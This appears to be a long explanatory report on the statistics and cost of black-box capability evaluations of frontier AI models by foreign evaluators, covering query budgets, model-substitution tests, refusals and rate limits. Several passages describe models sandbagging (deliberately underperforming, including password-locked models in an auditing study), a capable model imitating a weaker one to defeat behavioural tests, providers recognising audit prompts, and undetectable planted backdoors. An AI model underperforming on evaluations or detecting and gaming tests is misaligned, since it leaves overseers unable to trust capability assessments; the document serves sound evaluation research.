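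Other published correlations are far larger, but they mostly reflect differences between questions. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, 8,830 responses carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones because the same 350 prompts recurred. This correlation affects the precision of an average over prompts, but it doesn't measure how correlated repeated attempts at one task are. Correlation also makes asking a model to grade an answer ten times hardly better than asking once. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of an item by the same model are worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

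If every attempt fails, the evaluator can't tell whether the attempts are correlated, because every session has the same result. The evaluator can instead test for correlation on an easier task that the model sometimes solves, by checking whether the number of successes varies between accounts and days by more than the binomial distribution predicts. However, the service could still treat the harder task differently.

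### Testing which model is answering

A provider may update a model without notice, serve different versions to different accounts, or send some queries to a cheaper model. If only half of 1,000 failed attempts reached the advertised model, the upper limit on p, its chance of success per attempt, is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. If none did, the attempts provide no evidence about that model.

Gao and colleagues developed a test of whether two interfaces serve the same model, which works as follows:

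1. Send the same 25 prompts to both interfaces, ten times each, with the same settings.
2. For any two answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the interface returns only text.
3. Add the average count for pairs from the first interface to the average for pairs from the second, and subtract twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.
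4. Shuffle the answers between the two interfaces many times and recalculate. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the interfaces differ.

If the same model is behind both interfaces, the three averages should be equal apart from chance, so the result should be close to zero. If the averages are 12, 12 and 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

With 250 answers from each interface, the test detected a median of 77.4% of cases in which the researchers had stored a model at lower precision or added a watermark to its outputs. It always detected a swap between two different models, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces to Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar.

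Cai and colleagues had less success with subtle changes, and the same test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Such a small change may not affect capability much, so an evaluator should probably worry more about a provider that replaces the model for only some queries.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) calculates how many queries it takes to detect that a provider is sending some of them to a substitute model. The test requests random digits, because each model's digits are biased in a different way. Suppose the provider sends a share ε of queries to the substitute, which gives a telltale answer with probability q, and the real model never gives such an answer. The chance that m queries produce no telltale answer is (1 − εq)^m. This is the same formula as for no successes in m repeated samples, so a 95% chance of detection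 takes about 3/(εq) queries. If the substitute handles 5% of queries and all its answers are telltale, that is about 60 queries.

The measured numbers are close to this. For typical pairs of distinct commercial models, about 64 queries were enough to tell an interface that replaced 5% of its answers from one that replaced none, and eight were enough at 40%. When the two models' answers overlap heavily, the number of queries needed instead grows with 1/ε², so halving the share of replaced answers quadruples it.

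In a stricter version with 80 queries and 30% of answers replaced, Zhang and colleagues detected the substitution 85% of the time for 218 of 272 pairs of models, with false alarms in 1.7% of tests. The other 54 pairs, which included many close relatives, were too similar. This gap matters because the most convenient substitute for a rival's best model is an older or smaller one from the same family.

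These tests also become less reliable if the provider wants to defeat them. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises known test prompts and answers them with the advertised model, but answers all other prompts with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes an audit harder to recognise by using ordinary queries and sending each prompt only once. However, its test was weak at detecting partial substitution in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

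A pass covers only the prompts in the test. A provider that redirects only questions about hacking to another model would leave the answers about everything else unchanged. Ordinary retraining is easier to detect because it tends to affect answers on unrelated topics too. Gao and colleagues could often tell that a model had been retrained on code by testing it on encyclopedia text. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied their test to unofficial resellers and found several mismatches, warns against treating a pass as a certificate.

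All these methods need something to compare against. An evaluator can run the published weights of an open model. With a closed model, they can compare answers from two accounts or from different months, which can reveal a difference but can't show that either version is the rival's best. Developers often have stronger models that they have not released. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes in its *Progress Report* (2026) how it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A foreign evaluator with a public account has no such access, and no number of queries to the public model can place an upper bound on the internal model's capabilities.

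### Several hidden tries behind one answer

A service may generate several answers to a query and return the one it ranks highest. If it makes m independent tries, each correct with probability p, and always returns a correct answer when there is one, the observed success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With eight hidden tries, a success rate of 20% per query corresponds to a p of 2.8%.

Hidden tries don't affect a claim about what users of the service can do, because users get those tries too. They matter if the evaluator compares the rival's model with one that makes a single try per query, or estimates how much computation a success takes. With perfect selection, hidden tries also make failures more informative. After 300 failed queries with eight tries each, the upper limit on p per try is about 0.12%, compared with 1% for 300 failed queries with one try each.

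Poor selection can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. An evaluator who sees single answers will soon find a success. If the service instead generates 101 answers and picks the most common one, it returns the right answer less than 1% of the time, and the evaluator may record a long run of failures.

*When More Sampling Hurts* shows how large this gap can be. In its comparison of sessions, the small model found the right answer at least once in 256 attempts for 88% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one for only 45%. A service that returned only the most common answer from those attempts would score 45%, and asking it again would hardly help. An evaluator could easily mistake that score for the model's ceiling.

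### Refusals that look like inability

Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block suspicious questions or answers. If the service refuses with probability r and the model otherwise succeeds with probability q, the observed success rate is (1 − r)q. For example, if the service refuses 90% of requests and the model succeeds on 10% of the rest, the observed rate is 1%.

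An evaluator who counts refusals as failures therefore measures the service with its safeguards on. Suppose 300 queries produce 270 refusals and 30 failed attempts. The upper limit on the observed rate is 1%, but the limit on q is 9.5%, because only 30 attempts tested the ability. The rival's staff can switch the safeguards off, so q is the relevant rate for them.

Even 9.5% may be too low if the filter blocks answers based on their content. If it blocked working exploits and let broken ones through, the evaluator would see only failures. In the worst case, all 270 blocked answers would have worked.

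Refusals are not always obvious either. A service might return a vague answer or pass the request to a weaker model. One of the main objections to query-only testing in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is that an auditor can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. An evaluator can partly get around this with a harmless task that needs the same skill, such as finding an ordinary bug in a program. Success suggests that the filter explains the failures on the original task, although the harmless task may just be easier.

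### Underperformance and outside help

A model may also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its developer could train it to do badly on certain tests, or it could recognise a test and underperform without anyone having intended this. More attempts help only if the model sometimes reveals the ability it is hiding. If it succeeds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one success. If it never succeeds, its results are the same as those of a model without the ability.

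*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well experts can detect models that hide their abilities. One team at UK AISI and its partners prepared five models, two of which hid abilities in some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and labelled all three honest ones as sandbagging.

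Training recovered the hidden abilities much more effectively. A single correct demonstration of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The second team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag of their own accord. The study included only ten models, too few to estimate how often detection would succeed. For a foreign evaluator, the main obstacle is that this method requires training the model, which a public interface may not allow.

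Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant hidden behaviour that no feasible number of queries would find.

A rival might instead want its model to look stronger than it is. It could recognise a test and supply a stored answer, ask a human expert, or forward the question to a better model, perhaps one from the evaluator's own country. A success would then prove only that the service produced the answer. New, unpublished tasks rule out stored answers, and tight time limits make human help harder. Forwarding is harder to rule out, because a service that forwards only hard questions would pass an identity test based on random digits. The best check is to repeat the success with published weights on the evaluator's own computers.

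### The dispute over upper bounds

Researchers disagree about whether a model's failures in a black-box test, which uses only its inputs and outputs, can support an upper bound on its capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart accept such a bound only if evaluators outdo attackers. They doubt that evaluators can match a state, or even know how good they would have to be, because a state's abilities are largely secret. In their view, training the model to do its best does not fully solve this, because nobody can demonstrate a skill that humans lack.

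Casper and colleagues add that there are too many possible inputs to cover, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's behaviour on them without changing anything else. They want auditors to have access to the weights and to information about training. Two later papers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), also argue for deeper access where the stakes are high.

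Mahran (2026) proves the most general version of the sceptical argument in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. A model that can't tell two inputs apart has to treat them the same, and a model that can tell them apart can always do so too. A more capable model can therefore imitate a weaker one exactly, in which case no test of its behaviour will reveal the difference. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated.

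The proof shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a real model could produce one. The model would have to predict how the weaker model behaves on every question the evaluator might ask. But Taylor and colleagues' experiment suggests that an imitation that is far from perfect can fool experts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage over reading a developer's documents, but the guarantee fails if the provider recognises test prompts and treats the auditor differently from other users.

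Some developers already use such tests as upper bounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one company's policy, which is to run preliminary tests first and investigate further only if they cannot "rule out" a hazardous capability. The review gave the company half marks for showing that its methods match the efforts of likely attackers, because the company listed the methods without explaining why they would be enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues are more careful with their guarantee for milestones, because they state its assumptions.

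The two sides agree more than they appear to. Barnett and Thiergart accept an upper bound under a strong condition, and in *Declare and Justify* (2024) they ask developers to state and defend every assumption behind their tests. Mahran likewise accepts that a failure reveals a real limit if the model is cooperating. Neither side disputes the arithmetic for a test with no successes, but they disagree about whether the evaluator can justify the conditions attached to it.

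A developer testing its own model can justify many of these assumptions because it knows which version it is running, can turn off the filters and can train the model on demonstrations. A foreign evaluator with a public interface can justify very few, so the same 300 failures can support a reasonable claim about what an ordinary customer will get from the service but almost no claim about what the rival's own engineers could do with the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that even developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions.

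A foreign evaluator can test a model much better if the rival publishes its weights. The evaluator can then run the model on its own computers, which rules out caches, hidden tries, external filters, silent updates and outside help, and training can counteract refusals and some kinds of sandbagging. But the evaluator still can't be sure it has found the best setup, and the rival may have a stronger model that it hasn't published.

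## How many queries does a foreign evaluator need, and at what cost?

Even when every assumption behind a clean sheet holds, somebody has to pay for the attempts. An evaluator can work out the bill before sending the first query by fixing six things:

1. The claim, including the model, the task and the setup.
2. The number of attempts K that a real user could make.
3. The tolerated risk r, which is the largest acceptable chance that such a user succeeds at least once.
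4. The permitted error α, which is 5% for 95% confidence.
5. The number of tasks m that each need a separate claim.
6. The price of one attempt.

The rule for clean sheets then gives the number of attempts at each task,

n = K × ln(α/m) / ln(1 − r),

and the total cost is m × n × price. For a claim about p itself, the evaluator sets K to 1 and r to the largest p allowed.

UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 solved one difficult hacking puzzle for $1.73, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Suppose an evaluator has five puzzles that each cost $1.73 per attempt, and wants to show that a user with 20 attempts at any one of them has at most a 10% chance of solving it. If α is 5%, then α/m is 1% and n is 875, so the evaluator needs 4,375 attempts in total, which cost about $7,600.

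At 95% confidence and a 5% risk, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many attempts (n) as the user (K), whatever an attempt costs. An evaluator who pays the same prices as the user therefore has to spend about 58 times as much, or about $580,000 to limit the risk from a group with $10,000 to spend. A rival state that runs its own model pays only for chips and electricity, so the evaluator has to outspend it by an even larger multiple.

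The formula gives the minimum number of attempts, because a single success means more are needed. If the true p is 0.5%, the claim that p is below 1% is correct, but there is only a 22% chance that all 299 attempts fail. For that chance to exceed 90%, p has to be below about 0.035%.

Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer queries than showing that it can't. If the model succeeds one time in five, 14 attempts have a 95% chance of including a success, and the evaluator can stop at the first.

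### The price of an attempt

Developers charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Falcon Internet, a web host, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. CAISI (2026) used the developer's prices of $1.74 and $3.48 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. At these prices, a 500-token question with a 2,000-token answer, including reasoning, would cost about ten cents with Astra and less than one cent with DeepSeek.

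Long agent tasks cost more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports UK AISI's figures for a simulated network attack. One 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Task and model | Price per attempt | p at most 1% (299 attempts) | p at most 0.1% (2,995 attempts) | Risk at most 5% over 1,000 attempts (58,404 attempts) |
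|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.008 | $2 | $23 | $460 |
| Question, GPT-6 Astra | $0.105 | $31 | $310 | $6,100 |
| Hacking puzzle, GPT-5.5 | $1.73 | $520 | $5,200 | $101,000 |
| Network attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $360 | $3,600 | $69,500 |
| Network attack, GLM-5.2 | $46 | $13,800 | $138,000 | $2.7 million |
| Network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $25,400 | $255,000 | $5.0 million |

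For short questions, a small research group could afford the queries needed for even the strictest claim in the table. For network attacks, the cost varies widely by model. DeepSeek's is only $1.19 because an agent rereads its own history at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. Processing 100 million input tokens would cost $174 at the uncached price of $1.74 per million, but costs $1.45 at the cached price that CAISI lists, 1.45 cents per million. This kind of caching saves work on the prompt, but the model still generates a new answer each time, so the attempts are no less independent.

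Grading can cost more than the queries. In First Proof's test, GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for ten research problems, or $3.60 per attempt. At that rate, 299 attempts would cost about $1,100. If an expert needed one hour at $100 to check each proof, grading would add $29,900. Exploits and break-ins are cheaper to grade because a program can usually confirm them.

### The UK institute's hardest network

UK AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. It follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models, tested with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack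 a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median cost per successful run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median running times were 15.4 and 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its probability of success per run, p, at 78% or more with 95% confidence. At the median cost, 12 runs total about $2,000.

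An upper bound at the same price would need these budgets:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Runs, all failures | Cost at $168 | Total running time at 15.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| p at most 1% | 299 | $50,000 | 6 months |
| p at most 0.1% | 2,995 | $500,000 | 5 years |
| Risk at most 5% over 1,000 attempts | 58,404 | $9.8 million | 103 years |

Even with 100 runs in parallel, testing the last claim would take about a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

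These cost estimates are probably too low for a model that fails. The $168 is the median cost of a successful run, which ends when the model reaches the goal, whereas a failing model may continue until it hits its time or token limit. The total also depends on the mean cost per run, which a few expensive runs can push well above the median. At GPT-6 Astra's $429 per run, supporting the first claim would cost $128,000.

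Recording no successes from GPT-5.6 Sol would also not have shown what its successors could do. Sol came out in July, and by mid-November UK AISI had a model that succeeded every time. If an evaluator had spent $10 million establishing that Sol's p was tiny, the result might have been correct, but only for Sol. The institute adds that even Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

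A bound measured on one version of a model may not hold for another version with the same name. A later checkpoint (a saved stage of training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, while an earlier one completed it in three. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 37% of the time. But the later checkpoint also succeeded in three of ten attempts at an industrial network on which every earlier model had failed, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

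A configuration mistake gave the models more access to Zero Energy's internal systems than the institute intended. This weakens the conclusion from Astra's successes, because a real attacker would first have to get that access. Failures would be stronger evidence of a model's limits, since a model that fails with the extra access would presumably do no better without it.

### Evaluations of foreign models so far

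Governments have already tested foreign models, but with far fewer attempts than a useful upper bound on a rare success would need.

| Evaluator and model | Access | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Downloaded weights | Nine benchmarks, with only some of the 285 hacking puzzles |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Apparently one at each of 285 hacking puzzles |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Hosted model, before the weights were public | Ten on a simulated network |
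| UK AISI on Kimi K3.1 Pro | Interface | Ten on one of its new networks |
| UK AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Pre-release version, safeguards off | Twelve on Zero Energy |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of a setup. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It avoided the Chinese developers' interfaces and warned that they might give different results, especially for safeguards. It chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve it to customers, and it checked for errors by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. On mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so an evaluator who ignored the recommendation would have underestimated the model.

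GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the 285 hacking puzzles, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. These figures match one attempt per puzzle, since 112 successes in 285 attempts give a rate of 39.3% and a standard error of 2.9 points. One attempt per puzzle is enough to estimate the average success rate well, but not p for any one of the 173 unsolved puzzles.

UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is therefore based on a single benchmark and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. For the ten network attempts, they recorded how far each one got as well as whether it succeeded. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Averaging partial progress can show a difference that counting successes in ten attempts would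 leave uncertain, although it doesn't bound the chance of finishing.

The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three newer networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On one of them, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The 95% intervals run from 7% to 65% for Kimi and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so ten attempts each are too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, an evaluator would need about 290 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

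Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that UK AISI tested Kimi as released, through the interface, at about $42 per successful run, and tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. Kimi refused nothing, so refusals probably did not distort the comparison. Moonshot published the weights in November, so later evaluators can repeat the test on their own computers.

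American models are harder for a foreign evaluator to test because their developers keep the flagship models' weights private. UK AISI could test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards only because OpenAI cooperated. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, compares American and Chinese models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Without a developer's cooperation, an organisation like Concordia can access closed models only through an interface.

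Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers that withhold this access. These powers could free it from rate limits and refusals, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed to support a given claim.

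### Limits on the number of queries

Foreign evaluators often face limits on access before cost becomes an obstacle. Some models are closed to most outsiders for a time. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*). Other limits depend on region. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its interface in mainland China, and Anthropic also excludes companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based there. A Chinese evaluator might turn to unofficial resellers, who may supply a different model from the one advertised.

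Providers also limit how many tokens an account can use per minute, and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing these limits. Suppose an account can use a million tokens per minute and each attempt at a network attack uses 100 million. One attempt takes at least 100 minutes, 299 take about three weeks, and 58,404 take about 11 years. If each attempt is at a short question and uses 2,500 tokens, 58,404 attempts take about two and a half hours.

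A provider that notices an unusual account may change the model's behaviour. OpenAI's model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of hacking tasks looks much like an attacker and could trigger these extra refusals partway through a test. The later attempts would then have a lower p than the earlier ones.

Refusals also increase the number of queries an evaluator needs. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past safeguards. At that rate, an evaluator would have to send about 3,500 requests to get 299 attempts that aren't refused.

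Developers have a commercial reason to look for bulk querying, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It recommends penalizing illicit extraction, among other measures, so detection will probably become stricter.

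An honest evaluation can reach similar volumes if it tests the model as an agent. For short questions, 58,404 attempts are less than half a percent of the 16 million exchanges, but an agent sends a new query at every step. CAISI allowed up to 300 turns per task when it tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to develop exploits. At 300 turns per attempt, 299 attempts take about 90,000 queries, and 58,404 attempts take about 17.5 million.

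The obvious ways to avoid detection conflict with good testing. Identical prompts are easy to recognise, but varying them changes the setup that p describes. Spreading attempts over many accounts helps reveal whether the service treats accounts differently, but it resembles the fraud that providers look for. An evaluator who gets the developer's permission for a large test avoids this conflict, though the developer then knows which queries belong to the test.

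### Dividing a fixed budget between tasks and attempts

Suppose an evaluator can afford B attempts and has to divide them among m tasks. The best division depends on the claim.

For an average score over a whole population of tasks, more tasks are better. If σ² is the variance of p between tasks and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of the measured average is

σ²/m + w/B.

The first term comes from the choice of tasks and the second from chance variation between attempts at the same task. With the total number of attempts B fixed, only the first term shrinks as the number of tasks m grows. For 1,000 attempts and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 tasks, 3.2 with 100 tasks and 9.2 with ten. One attempt per task, as CAISI seems to have used for the hacking puzzles, is therefore efficient for this purpose. If the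 claim covers only the tasks in the test, the first term disappears and the way attempts are divided among tasks doesn't affect the precision.

For a claim that a model rarely succeeds, the division matters a great deal. About $50,000 buys 300 runs at the price of Zero Energy. If all of them fail, the 95% upper limits are:

| Tasks × attempts at each | Average p over the tasks | p on any one task | Success within 10 attempts at any one task |
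|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 10 × 30 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 × 3 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 × 1 | 1.0% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The limit on the average is the same in every row, so reporting only this number would hide how little the evaluator knows about each task. An attacker needs to succeed at only one task and can pick the most promising. If one break-in would be a disaster, the evaluator should concentrate on a few tasks that represent the threat.

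A direct estimate of pass@k over a whole test needs at least k attempts per task, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce that number. A budget of 10,000 attempts therefore covers at most 100 tasks when k = 100. To forecast pass@k for a larger k, the evaluator can give extra attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, as Kazdan and colleagues propose. In their simulations, this helped most when there were many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. In one simulation, a single task had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt, and all the others had between a 10% and 30% chance.

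The same idea can be used for upper bounds by testing in two rounds. Suppose an evaluator has 40 tasks and 1,000 attempts. The first round makes five attempts at each task, 200 in total, and the model succeeds at least once on 20 of the tasks. Those tasks need no more attempts, since the model has shown that it can do them. The remaining 800 attempts are split among the other 20 tasks, 40 for each. If all of these fail, the upper limit on p is 7.2% for any one task, or 13.9% if the evaluator wants all 20 limits to hold at once. These limits leave out the five first-round failures on each task because the evaluator used them to choose which tasks to test further.

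An evaluator can also skip some tasks and predict the results from other models' scores. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the hacking puzzles, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the predicted success probability is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. DeepSeek's predicted success rate is 6.6% on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, and 0.8% on a task that GPT-5.5 solves one time in ten. Confirming the 0.8% rate would take hundreds of attempts.

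The prediction needs few queries because the method assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. That assumption fails if a rival's model has an unusual strength, which is what an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities wants to find. Predicted scores are therefore better for choosing which tasks to test than for setting an upper limit on the model's abilities.

An evaluator should also save some of the budget for future models. With $100,000 a year and a price of $168 per run, an evaluator who spends everything on one model can make 595 runs and, if all fail, limit its p to 0.5%. Splitting the money evenly among four releases allows 148 runs on each and, if all fail, limits each model's p to 2.0%. The four looser limits are probably more useful, because GPT-5.6 Sol's failures revealed little about the models that followed it.
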